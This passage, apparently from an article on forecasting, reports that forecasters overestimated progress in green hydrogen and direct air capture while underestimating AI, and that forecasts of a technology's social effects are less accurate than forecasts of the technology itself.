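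The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The forecasters seem to have expected all technologies to advance at a moderate pace, so they underestimated AI and overestimated heavy equipment that few customers had a reason to buy.

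Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, though the group's median forecast beat most individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events, which favour simple rules.

Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not necessarily lead to better forecasts of its effects. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal could still have been badly wrong about its effect on productivity by 2026.
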